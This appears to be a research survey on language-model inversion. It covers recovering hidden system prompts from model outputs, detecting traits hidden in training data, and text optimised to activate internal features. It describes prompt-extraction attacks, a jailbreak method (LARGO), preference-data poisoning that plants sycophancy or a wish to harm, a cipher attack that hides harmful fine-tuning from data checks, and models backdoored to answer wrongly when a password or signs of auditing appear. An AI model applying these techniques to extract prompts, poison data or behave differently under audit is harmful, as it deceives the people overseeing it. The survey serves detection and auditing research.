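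They then trained a second language model to predict the prompt from the distribution, using a collection of 2.3 million prompts. It recovered 27% of the test prompts for Llama-2-7B word for word. Some services hide the probabilities but let users raise a token's score. An attacker can then work out each token's probability by finding how much its score must be raised to make it the top choice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 16 bits of precision, this takes about half a million queries.

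Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues showed in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) that most of those queries are unnecessary. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels the softmax's normalizing term and leaves a linear equation in those entries. About D equations are therefore enough to determine a state with D entries, up to a fixed linear transformation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means about 4,600 probabilities instead of 100,277.

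This saving made it practical to use the distributions at many steps of a reply. With 64 steps, Nazir and colleagues recovered 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23% for the best version of the 2023 method. On two sets of prompts unlike the training data, they recovered 60% of coding requests but only 13% of general chat requests exactly.

Other methods need only the text of the replies. According to *PTP* (2026), one earlier method uses about 64 replies per prompt, while its own method uses one. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who sees a single reply to a user's prompt from an attacker who collects many replies produced under the same system prompt.

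SALVE also works from many replies under one system prompt, but it doesn't need a separate model trained on pairs of prompts and outputs. It uses gradients, so it needs full access to the model it searches with.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a system prompt tells a "teacher" model to love cats and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. Researchers discard replies that contain anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student", usually a copy of the same model, on the rest. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal more often, although its training data did not include the system prompt.

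The effect is fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead.

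In Hu and colleagues' setup, the teacher's numbers are outputs of a known hidden prompt. If the prompt changed the numbers at all, a search might find that prompt without training a student.

### How SALVE works

The loss is the average negative log-probability that the original model gives the teacher's replies under a candidate system prompt. This is the objective used for evil twins, averaged over many queries. The method combines a soft prompt with a search over sentences:

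1. Train a soft prompt of 128 vectors in the place of the system prompt.
2. Ask the same model to repeat its system prompt, and start its answer with something like an opening quotation mark so that it complies. Sample 64 possible first sentences.
3. Use each sentence as the system prompt, without the soft prompt, and compute the loss on 256 training examples.
4. Keep the four sentences with the lowest loss, and sample 16 possible next sentences for each.
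5. Repeat for up to 12 rounds, and return the text with the lowest loss found at any point.

The search in steps 3 to 5 is useful because the model often answers step 2 with a generic line such as "You are a helpful assistant" or repeats the user's request. Scoring unfinished prompts works because the loss after the first few sentences generally predicts the loss of the whole prompt.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had already asked a model to describe a trained vector. They added one new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, so that using the word to request a kind of answer produced, for example, flattery or very short replies. They then asked the model what the word meant, and tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. On average across seven traits, the trained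 words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour, and longer descriptions produced 83%. A second model wrote these longer descriptions by summarising the first model's answers to a questionnaire.

A readable description can still be misleading. Hewitt and colleagues asked the model Gemma for synonyms of a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, and it suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 43 sentences to 16, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies also became much shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". The "lack" example is a collision in ordinary English, since few people would expect the word to mean "brief".

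LARGO, a 2025 method for getting harmful requests past a model's safety training, also turns soft prompts into written descriptions. It starts a new soft prompt from each description and repeats the cycle several times. The aim is fluent text that gets past perplexity filters. SALVE trains the soft prompt only once and puts the remaining effort into choosing sentences.

### Finding the animal in the numbers

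Hu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and collected 10,000 number sequences from it for each animal. A typical reply was "873, 762, 654, 546, 435, 324, 213, 102". They ran every method five times per animal and checked whether the recovered prompt named the animal. They also used each recovered prompt as a system prompt and asked the model for its favourite animal. They scored fluency with the same Qwen model, and a lower score means more predictable text.

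| Prompt or method | Loss on the numbers | Runs that named the animal | Replies choosing the animal | Fluency (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% | 2.80 |
| No prompt | 0.523 | – | 4% | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% | 2.46 |
| SALVE with complete descriptions instead of beam search | 0.441 | 18 of 20 | 86% | 2.89 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% | 2.51 |
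| GBDA: gradients on a probability distribution over tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% | 12.93 |
| PGD: gradients on blends of tokens | 0.461 | 0 of 20 | 7% | 13.58 |
| GCG: token-swap search | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% | 11.70 |
| AutoDAN: left-to-right search with gradients | 0.511 | 0 of 20 | 6% | 9.45 |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 0.517 | 0 of 20 | 7% | 4.38 |
| OPRO: a language model proposes prompts and sees their scores | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% | 5.29 |

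SALVE closed 76% of the gap in loss between no prompt and the true prompt. Its best prompt for the cat data describes an assistant "with a profound love for cats" and continues in that style for several sentences. The true prompt is shorter, but a reader would think they give the same instruction.

Most of the success comes from asking the model to describe the soft prompt, since LARGO and the version without beam search did nearly as well. The searches that work directly on tokens returned strings such as "-as fungal NK Willow schoolTake intelligence". A few of these strings contain hints, much as evil twins keep some keywords of the original. GBDA's best string for the cat data includes "Animals", "likes" and "loving" but doesn't mention cats.

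OPRO had no access to gradients and used GPT-5.4-mini to propose prompts from sample data and the scores of earlier attempts. The proposals were sensible descriptions of the visible task, such as a "strict numeric puzzle solver", but they fitted the numbers worse than no prompt. A person reading the data would probably make the same mistake, because nothing in the numbers suggests an animal.

### A match on one set of queries

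GBDA's strings fit the numbers in the owl data almost as well as LARGO's sentences, with an average loss of 0.460 compared with 0.457. But when Hu and colleagues asked for a favourite animal, LARGO's prompts produced owls in 39% of replies and GBDA's in 6%.

Two prompts can therefore be functionally similar on one set of queries and not on another. Suppose a love of cats makes the teacher choose slightly more 7s. A string that favours 7s would fit the numbers as well as a prompt about cats, but it would have no effect on the teacher's answer to a question about pets. The proof that only the true prompt fits perfectly doesn't rule out such a string, because no method in the table achieved a perfect fit.

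The search for evil twins compares replies to the bare prompt, so a twin might stop matching the original once a user adds a follow-up question. A stronger test of equivalence would fit a prompt on one kind of query and measure the KL divergence on another. Hu and colleagues' question about favourite animals is a simple version of this test, but it checks a single trait instead of the whole distribution.

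Even among readable prompts, a lower loss does not always mean that the prompt describes the right trait. LARGO's best-fitting prompt for the owl data, which describes an assistant inspired by "the beauty and elegance of cats", had a lower loss than both of the LARGO prompts that named owls. The numbers may partly encode a general enthusiasm for animals, which a prompt about the wrong animal can also reproduce.

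### Whether fluency costs accuracy

Readable prompts don't have to fit the data less well in this experiment, even though the fluency penalty raised GCG's loss. The true prompt is fluent and has the lowest loss of all. GCG could have produced it, because Hu and colleagues set the length of GCG's strings to match it. But the token-swap search failed to find it, although it used about 4 hours of computing time per run, compared with 1.5 for SALVE.

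A second experiment supports this explanation. Hu and colleagues told the teacher to use only the digits 6 and 7, which leaves obvious traces in the numbers. The loss was 1.252 with no prompt and 0.138 with the true one. GCG now reached 0.334, and its prompts referred to the digits in four of five runs. With the fluency penalty, its loss rose to 1.005 and its prompts referred to the digits in only one run. SALVE reached 0.208 with readable prompts and OPRO reached 0.429, and both methods produced prompts that referred to the digits in all five runs.

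The penalty probably hurts because GCG changes one token at a time. Turning one sentence into another this way usually requires passing through several ungrammatical versions, which the penalty discourages. SALVE avoids these intermediate steps by adding whole sentences.

GCG's settings may also have made it look weaker than it is. Each step used only four training examples, so random differences between examples could easily hide the small signal in the animal data. GBDA and PGD used 32 per step and reached lower losses. Hu and colleagues also didn't try starting a token-swap search from one of SALVE's prompts, although a good starting point made a large difference for evil twins.

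Fluency may still have a real drawback when no readable prompt produced the outputs. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving the teacher its preference for an animal through steering, which means adding a fixed vector to its hidden states. SALVE's prompts named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs, and many of them were odd. One prompt for wolves is a request for a poem followed by "howling" repeated dozens of times. In another 36 runs, the search evaluated a prompt that named the animal but returned a different one with a lower loss. A prompt that fits the data better can therefore be a less useful description of the trait.

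### Traits that the student does not learn

SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had little effect on students. Two Llama 3 students hardly changed their preferences after standard LoRA training, but SALVE could usually find the animal in the numbers their teachers had produced.

Hu and colleagues reasoned that a student would learn more if its training worked more like learning a new system prompt. They added 16 random tokens or a row of emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. In a separate experiment, they trained only the embeddings. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning and produced it in the Llama models. Training only the embeddings doesn't use LoRA, so this result counts against Nief and colleagues' claim that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, but not against their evidence that it depends on the training set-up.

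A developer can't show that a dataset is clean by training one student on it and finding no change, because a different training method might bring out a trait that the first one didn't.

### Hidden traits in preference data

Number sequences are an artificial case, so Hu and colleagues also used real preference data. Each example has a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. A method called Logit-Linear Selection can hide a trait in such data without writing any new text:

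1. Compute how much more likely the teacher finds the preferred answer than the rejected one, as a difference in log-probability.
2. Compute the same difference with a system prompt that describes the trait.
3. Subtract the first difference from the second and adjust the result for length.
4. Keep the examples with the highest scores.

If the difference is 5 nats without the prompt and 8 nats with it, the score before the length adjustment is 3. Hu and colleagues kept 25,000 of 740,000 examples for each of two traits, sycophancy (agreeing with users and flattering them) and a wish to harm people. They shortened every answer to 20 tokens. Training on the examples selected for a trait strengthened that trait in several models, including ones unrelated to the teacher.

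They ran SALVE three times on each of five models. Claude Sonnet 5 then read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what the data would teach a model. In a second call, Claude judged whether any guess was right. The score is the share of ten such attempts that succeeded.

| Method | Sycophancy | Wish to harm |
|---|---|---|
| SALVE | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| SALVE without beam search | 0.46 | 0.44 |
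| LARGO, best of three settings | 0.70 | 0.42 |

SALVE did clearly better than LARGO on the second trait but not on the first. Its results also varied from run to run. On the sycophancy data, one recovered prompt contains the line "100% never say no", while another contains an instruction to be mean. A developer would need to run the search several times and look for what the prompts have in common.

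On randomly chosen preference data, nearly all the scores were zero. The highest was 0.4 for sycophancy, from a run that returned an empty prompt. Claude had no text to base its guess on, so sycophancy must be a fairly common guess, and moderate scores for it mean little.

Hu and colleagues also tested SALVE on an attack in which someone teaches a model a cipher with harmless examples, then trains it on harmful answers written in that cipher. A company checking the training data would see only scrambled text. Across two models and four ciphers, at least one of the four runs in each case recovered a prompt that gave harmful instructions or mentioned a harmful topic. When they searched with a model that hadn't learned the cipher, all but one of the prompts were generic.

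### What a recovered prompt leaves out

The method depends on a model's ability to describe a soft prompt, and nobody yet understands this ability well. The descriptions can include invented details, such as a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs" in one prompt from the sycophancy data. The descriptions also reflect the habits of the model that writes them. Qwen's prompts sometimes switch to Chinese, and Gemma 4's prompts in the cipher test often promised to refuse harmful requests, which reveals the topic of the hidden data but reverses the instruction.

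The theory behind the search also holds only approximately in practice. It assumes unlimited, unfiltered replies sampled from the model's full distribution, but Hu and colleagues usually sampled from a restricted set of likely tokens and discarded badly formatted replies. The true prompt still had the lowest loss, though nothing guarantees this for other datasets.

All the main tests used data that someone had deliberately given a hidden trait. Hu and colleagues made the task harder by mixing the animal data with unrelated numbers. SALVE still identified the animal until the data was diluted to about the point where it no longer changed a student's preferences. Ordinary training data may have several effects at once, and a single prompt might describe only the strongest. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing such data into parts and recovering a separate prompt for each.

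## Fluent text built to activate a chosen internal feature

SALVE searches for a text that accounts for a model's outputs. A search can also look for a text that strongly activates one neuron or latent inside the model. This technique, called feature visualisation, began with image networks. The model represents texts that strongly activate the same latent as alike in at least one respect, even if a reader would never group them together.

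The match is much looser than in a metamer, which must reproduce a whole stage of activations. Here it concerns a single number. A neuron's activation is one number that a layer computes at each token position. A latent's activation measures how far the hidden state h points in the latent's direction w:

a = max(0, w · h + b)

where b is a learned offset. Most latents come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a dictionary of thousands. Because so few directions are active at once, each tends to stand for one kind of content, while a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds.

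The standard way to find out what a latent responds to is to run the model on a large collection of text and list the passages with the highest activations. One scan covers thousands of latents, but it can only find text already in the collection. Optimising a text takes new computation for every latent, but it can produce text that isn't in the collection.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Token-swap search can maximise an activation, but it produces gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added fluency to the objective. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

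activation − λ · cross-entropy

Cross-entropy here is the logarithm of the perplexity, and λ sets how much fluency counts. These are two of the prompts that EPO found for a neuron in layer 27 of the model Pythia-12B:

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score with λ = 0.1 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.02 | 4.13 | 2.61 | −1.11 |
| selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 7.35 | 3.85 | −2.76 |

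The less fluent prompt wins when λ is 0.1 and loses when λ is 1. The best value depends on the neuron and on how readable the text needs to be, so EPO searches with several values at once:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, and give each a different λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Use gradients to shortlist 512 tokens for each position, and make 32 copies of each prompt with one random swap from the shortlist.
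3. For each λ, keep whichever of the 256 candidates scores best, even if it descends from another λ's prompt.
4. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts but one and rebuild the population from it.

The search produces a series of prompts ranging from fairly readable text with moderate activation to gibberish with high activation. The restarts in step 4 only partly help the search escape dead ends. In 60 runs on one neuron, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

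### The "example" neuron

That neuron, in layer 10, responds to phrases that introduce an example. One prompt, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", reached an activation of 7.3. Its cross-entropy was 3.5 nats, slightly below the average of 3.7 for 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large text collection. Other successful prompts contained the Spanish "ejemplo", the misspelling "Exsample" and sequences of such phrases, as in "ie example, if". A dataset scan would be unlikely to find these sequences, which suggest that the neuron combines evidence from several phrases.

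Looking only at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can hide its other uses. For this neuron, prompts on many subjects produced activations of up to about 5, but nearly all prompts above that level involved examples.

Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts for this neuron with the 64 examples that activated it most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those examples did.

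This advantage did not hold in a broader test, on 50 random directions in each of seven layers. EPO's prompts aligned the hidden state with these directions better than any text in a scan of 100 million tokens, but only when there was no limit on how strange the prompts could be. With cross-entropy capped at 6, about two standard deviations above the average for real text, the best text from the scan did slightly better. Much of the gain from optimisation therefore seems to come from text unlike ordinary writing. Such text is useful for learning how a feature behaves on unusual inputs, but less useful for learning what it normally does.

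### From neurons to latents

Thompson and colleagues suggested targeting latents next. According to Cardoso and colleagues, a follow-up later in 2024 found that EPO also worked well on latents and produced moderately interpretable prompts.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this problem. It now has 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the detailed results cover only the 102 from Gemma. The researchers chose latents that differ in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages.

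They also extended EPO in two ways, both meant to make changes that no single swap can:

- **EPO-Assist** shows the current prompts and their activations to GPT-4o every 50 rounds, and asks for fluent variations to add to the population.
- **EPO-Inpainting** freezes the quarter of tokens with the highest activations every 15 rounds, and freezes each other token with a probability of 25%. LLaDA, a language model that can use the text on both sides of a gap, then rewrites the rest. In a 36-token prompt, that is about 20 tokens.

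The table shows the results for peak activation. Graham and colleagues divided each activation by the highest value recorded for that latent in a dataset, and counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats.

| Source of the text | Average relative activation | Latents on which it beat plain EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60% |
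| Token-swap search (GCG) | 2.11 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 3% |
| Strongest dataset examples | 0.85 | 4% |

All three versions of EPO did far better than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had a description of each latent and the dataset examples that activated it most strongly. EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting's lead over plain EPO is much less certain. EPO-Assist's 57% has a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 66%, and the interval for EPO-Inpainting's 60% starts at 51%.

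The ranking also depends on the target. When the researchers measured the average activation over the whole text instead of the peak, GCG beat each version of EPO on 60% to 68% of latents.

Some of these texts are fluent only in a loose sense. A cross-entropy of 9 nats means a perplexity of about 8,100, while Thompson and colleagues' cap of 6 nats corresponds to about 400. Five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from another part of the benchmark, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with low cross-entropy. But Graham and colleagues' sentences ranged from near-gibberish to GPT-4o's polished prose, so any reasonable measure could put them in order. Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and fluency, but many of their texts were repetitive.

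Some of the optimised texts revealed errors in the published descriptions of latents. The dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. The description of another latent misled GPT-4o, but texts optimised with EPO showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1".

### Switching a behaviour

ContextBench also tests whether a fluent edit to a text can change the model's output. In one task, the method rewrites a sentence in a short story so that a different word becomes the likely ending. In the original story, a hiker who "checked the weather forecast and packed extra water" reaches the summit "triumphant". EPO changed the sentence to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which favours "injured".

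Other solutions satisfied the wording of the goal but not its intent. To make a healthcare plan sound "rash", EPO wrote "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which points to the skin condition. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO put the target word into the sentence 8 times and EPO-Assist twice. GPT-4o, which was given the target word, beat EPO on 87.5% of stories, so gradients add little when a capable model is told what the text needs to do.

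They should matter more when the cause is hidden. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the input contained a password, then used EPO to search for text that made wrong answers likely. EPO found the password "flower" in 5.1% of cases but never found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", because finding one word of a longer password earned no reward. Some of its prompts caused wrong answers in other ways. For example, one included an instruction to "name an alphabet and all the letters", which distracts the model from the question.

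A different model gave wrong answers when a system log contained signs that someone was auditing the model. EPO failed to find this trigger from the answers alone. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a direction in the hidden states that separates inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, and used it as EPO's target. The resulting texts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. An internal target can therefore guide a search much better than an output can, but training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

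### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues built ADAPT to combine beam search and token-swap search, which tend to fail on different latents:

1. Run three separate beam searches, which insert likely tokens in the middle of a text as well as at the end.
2. Start the main search from the ten best prompts found at any stage, which keep their division into three groups.
3. In each of 25 rounds, choose at random between swaps that the gradient favours and swaps to tokens that the model considers likely in that position.
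4. Keep the two best prompts in each group. Fill the remaining places with the candidates that most improve on their group's previous best, and limit how many places one group can take.

The insertions in step 1 matter because Cardoso and colleagues measure the activation at the last token. If a latent responds only to "foo", a search that can only append would produce "foo foo foo", even though changing the words before a single "foo" might work better. Separate groups prevent minor variations of one prompt from taking over the population.

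To compare latents with very different activations, the researchers divide the prompt's activation by that of the strongest dataset example. For example, an activation of 12 against a dataset maximum of 10 gives a ratio of 1.2. They also report where the prompt would rank among the 15 strongest examples.

On 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of them, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, a beam search, on 84.0%. The comparison disadvantages EPO because it counts only activation, while EPO uses part of its search to find fluent alternatives. EPO also ran for 50 rounds with six prompts, compared with 300 rounds and eight prompts in the original EPO experiments.

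ADAPT can also look for one text that activates two latents. Simply adding the activations a and b would let the search ignore one of them, so it maximises

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

For a pair of latents, activations of 10 and 0 score 10, while 9 and 1 score about 3,260, and 5 and 5 score 5,120. ADAPT's prompt for a latent that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets contains "Stark magnet", after the film character Tony Stark. For some pairs, no prompt can activate both latents, for instance when each needs a different word in the same position.

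### Whether a fluency penalty helps

Researchers thought that penalising improbable text might keep the search from getting stuck in gibberish and might make the results easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested both ideas by adding such a penalty to GCG.

On 50 mostly difficult latents, activations fell as the weight of the fluency penalty, λ, rose from 0.3 to 9. Three raters, including one of the researchers, scored the interpretability of prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Prompts found with λ at 1 scored about the same as prompts found with no penalty. Activation predicted the ratings better, with a correlation of 0.645 between a GCG prompt's rank-based activation strength and its rating. Prompts that activated a latent more strongly than every dataset example were nearly always interpretable, even without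 a fluency constraint.

The raters had already seen an explanation of each latent and its strongest examples. The scores therefore measure how easily someone can recognise a known pattern in a prompt. Working out an unknown pattern from gibberish is harder, so fluency might help more with that task.

The test also applied the same λ to every latent, although activations vary widely between latents. A penalty of 9 points per nat is severe for a latent whose activation never exceeds 10 but mild for one that reaches several hundred. EPO uses a range of weights, so it doesn't need a single value that suits every latent.

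Still, the result is convincing for the kind of search it tested. As in the search for hidden prompts, a penalty can block improvements that require more than one swap. Thompson and colleagues had noted that the search can fail to find even a single word if that word consists of two tokens.

Proposing fluent text seems to work better than penalizing disfluent text during the search. ADAPT, which human raters ranked highest for fluency, draws many of its tokens from the model's own predictions. It also applies a fluency penalty, but the penalty stays small until late in the search. EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting get fluent text from a language model, and their activations were at least as high as plain EPO's. Natural semantic collisions got much of their fluency from a shortlist of likely words.

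### Training a model to write the text

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, took this idea further. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write a text for any given direction in the original model's hidden states:

1. Add the direction to the copy's hidden state at a placeholder token, near the start of the network.
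2. Train the copy on eight million pairs of a direction and a text that activates it.
3. Continue with reinforcement learning. The copy writes texts, the original model reads them, and the reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and any of the last 16 hidden states.

The reward includes a small penalty for length but no term for fluency. The generated texts were still slightly more predictable to another model, Gemma-4-31B, than the human-written passages whose hidden states they imitated. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the generated text at least as coherent as the original passage in 67% of pairs, though it preferred the original more often than the generated text.

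On hidden states from 486 new web passages, the best of eight generated texts had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the best match in 10 million tokens of real text. On a subset of 64, EPO and GCG reached only about 0.40 and 0.39. Both optimised a slightly different version of the score, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Writing 64 texts took 3.4 seconds of GPU time, while one EPO search took 932 seconds. These figures exclude the GPU time used to train the writer.

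These texts come close to being fluent collisions in hidden states. For a news passage that breaks off at "milk from different mothers contained", one imitation mentions that "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria", with a similarity of 0.88. The imitation keeps the sentence structure but changes the subject from milk to guts. At that similarity, the component in other directions is still nearly half as long as the whole vector, which is large enough to account for the difference between milk and guts.

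The method was less successful on latents. The best of eight texts activated a latent 89% of the time, but it activated the latent more strongly than the strongest example in 10 million tokens only 31% of the time. For the rarest quarter of latents, the activation rate fell to 62%. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run EPO or GCG on these latents, so nobody yet knows which method is best for them.

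### What an activating text proves

Anyone with access to the model can run a text through it and confirm that the text activates the latent. A written description of the latent can't provide this proof. The activation alone doesn't show which part of the text is responsible, so Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token. If every replacement sharply lowers the activation, that exact token matters.

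The text also doesn't show what else activates the latent. De Schamphelaere and colleagues asked a language model to describe 512 latents from texts generated to activate them, then had it use each description to pick out real passages that activate the latent. The model found 38% of those passages, compared with 71% when it used descriptions based on dataset examples. It wrongly accepted only about 1% of the other passages, compared with 9%. The descriptions based on generated texts were thus accurate but too narrow. Choosing a more varied set of texts barely helped, perhaps because all the texts for a latent tend to illustrate the same aspect of it.

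Even a complete list of activating texts would not show how the latent affects the model's reply, because its activation is measured partway through the model and later layers may make little use of it. To test its effect, a researcher would have to change the activation while keeping the text fixed, and see whether the reply changes.

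## Sentences on which two language models disagree

A text that strongly activates a latent is evidence about one model. To compare models with each other and with people, researchers search for controversial pairs, sentences that two models rank in opposite order of probability. People then choose the sentence they find more likely, and their choice shows which model agrees with them on that pair.

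In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) built hundreds of these pairs using nine language models, all from 2020 or earlier.

### Using one model to test another

If GPT-2 gives sentence A a higher probability than sentence B, and ELECTRA ranks them the other way, at most one of these rankings can match human judgment. The experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which one does, so the search for such pairs can run without human judgments.

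This avoids a common problem with adversarial examples in text. A researcher who replaces a word with a synonym has to assume that the correct answer stays the same, but Golan and colleagues point out that many such methods change the meaning. In their own experiment, people judged the generated stimuli, as in the recognition tests on metamers.

This comparison works only if people have a clear preference, since an even split isn't evidence against either model. It also can't reveal a mistake that both models make.

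### Replacing one word at a time

The search starts from a natural sentence n and gives the two models different roles. It looks for a sentence s that minimises

ln P(s | rejecting model)

subject to

ln P(s | accepting model) ≥ ln P(n | accepting model)

The accepting model's probability acts as a fluency constraint. In the searches for evil twins and latents, fluency was a penalty that a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh. Here it is a fixed limit. The steps are:

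1. Take an eight-word sentence from Reddit.
2. Choose one of the eight positions, covering all of them before returning to any.
3. Search a vocabulary of 29,157 words for the replacement that most lowers the rejecting model's probability without breaking the constraint.
4. Stop after eight failed attempts in a row.
5. Return to the original sentence, swap the models' roles and repeat.

One search began with "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". It produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys" when GPT-2 was the rejecting model and ELECTRA the accepting one, and "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling" when the roles were swapped.

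The constraint guarantees that the two new sentences form a controversial pair. GPT-2 gives the Diddy sentence a slightly higher probability than the original and the "Nothing" sentence a lower one. ELECTRA gives the Diddy sentence a lower probability than the original and the "Nothing" sentence one at least as high. Most readers would probably find the Diddy sentence more natural, which would favour GPT-2.

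Step 3 is quick for simple models, which can score all 29,157 versions of the sentence. For GPT-2, the search tried only words to which the model gave a reasonably high probability after the preceding ones. This search is less thorough, and some starting sentences led to much stronger disagreements than others. Golan and colleagues therefore ran the search on 100 sentences for each pair of models and kept the 10 with the strongest disagreement, while making sure that the original sentences ranged from improbable to probable.

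They also selected controversial pairs from 231,725 real eight-word sentences from Reddit. In each pair, each model ranked a different sentence in the upper half of the collection and the other as low as possible.

### The experiment with people

Two of the nine models were n-gram models, which estimate a word's probability from how often it follows the previous one or two words in a large collection of text. Two were recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. The other five were the transformers BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2.

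One hundred native English speakers in the United States chose which sentence of each pair they were more likely to encounter in speech or writing, and rated their confidence. Golan and colleagues asked for a choice because ratings of single sentences depend on what a person has just read. They divided the participants into ten groups of ten and gave each group different sentences. Each person judged 144 controversial or altered pairs, 9 random pairs of real sentences, and 12 attention checks that paired a real sentence with a scrambled copy. The researchers replaced 21 people who failed more than one attention check.

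People don't always agree, so no model can match every answer. If eight out of ten people choose the same sentence, the best possible score on that pair is 80%. The researchers estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, by predicting each person's choice from the majority vote of the other nine in the group. A model that scores below this estimate misses something that people have in common.

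| Pairs | Models significantly below the noise ceiling | Most accurate models |
|---|---|---|
| Random real sentences | 0 of 9 | No significant differences |
| Real sentences selected for disagreement | 6 of 9 | GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
| Two synthetic sentences | 8 of 9 | GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA |
| A real sentence and a synthetic one that the model accepts | 9 of 9 | All below 50% |
| All trials together | 9 of 9 | GPT-2 |

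Random sentence pairs couldn't separate the models because, on average, two models ranked 84.5% of the pairs the same way. Even the simplest model, a table of two-word frequencies, predicted human choices quite well on random pairs, and its weaknesses appeared only on controversial pairs.

The scores on controversial pairs need careful interpretation because the design forces the models' average score to be 50%, as in Reznik and colleagues' test of image classifiers. Golan and colleagues report that the weakest models fell far below chance on synthetic pairs, but this partly reflects the strongest models' success. A model's score also depends on its opponents, so a good model would score lower if all the others were equally good. The comparison with the noise ceiling is more informative, as is the analysis of all trials, which scores every model on the same sentences.

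### What counts as a mistake

One selected pair is "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 assigns the second sentence about 100 million times the probability of the first, while ELECTRA assigns the first about 370 million times the probability of the second. All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust.

GPT-2 failed to predict their choice, but its probabilities may still reflect how often people write such sentences. Both sentences come from Reddit, and Vernon Roche is a character in the *Witcher* video games. A person who has never heard the name will think the sentence unlikely, but the name may have appeared often in the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. The experiment therefore measures how well a model predicts people's intuitions about likelihood, which can differ from how often people write something.

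People also agreed less about the selected pairs than about the others. At least nine out of ten people made the same choice on 37% of the selected pairs, compared with 52% of random pairs, 60% of pairs of synthetic sentences and 68% of pairs with one real and one synthetic sentence.

### When people prefer the original

In some trials, people chose between an original sentence and an altered version to which the accepting model assigned an equal or higher probability. If the model's probabilities matched human judgment, people would choose the altered sentence at least half the time, but they preferred the original for all nine models. When GPT-2 was the accepting model and the two-word frequency table was the rejecting one, people chose the altered sentence in only 22 of 100 trials.

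These are some of the worst failures. All ten people who saw each pair chose the original.

| Accepting model | Original sentence and its log-probability | Altered sentence and its log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | I always cover for him and make excuses. (−36.46) | We either wish for it or ourselves do. (−36.15) |
| BERT | There were no guns in the Bronze Age. (−48.48) | There is rich finds from the Bronze Age. (−48.46) |
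| RoBERTa | This is why I will never understand boys. (−46.88) | This is why I will never kiss boys. (−46.75) |

Finding such failures doesn't require a strong second model, since the frequency table was the rejecting model in both the GPT-2 and the RoBERTa example. It captures little about language, but lowering the probability it gave to a sentence was enough to move the search towards sentences that the better model overrated.

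The same trials provide much less evidence about the rejecting models. The search had lowered the probability these models gave the altered sentence, so even a poor model would rank the original higher, as people usually did.

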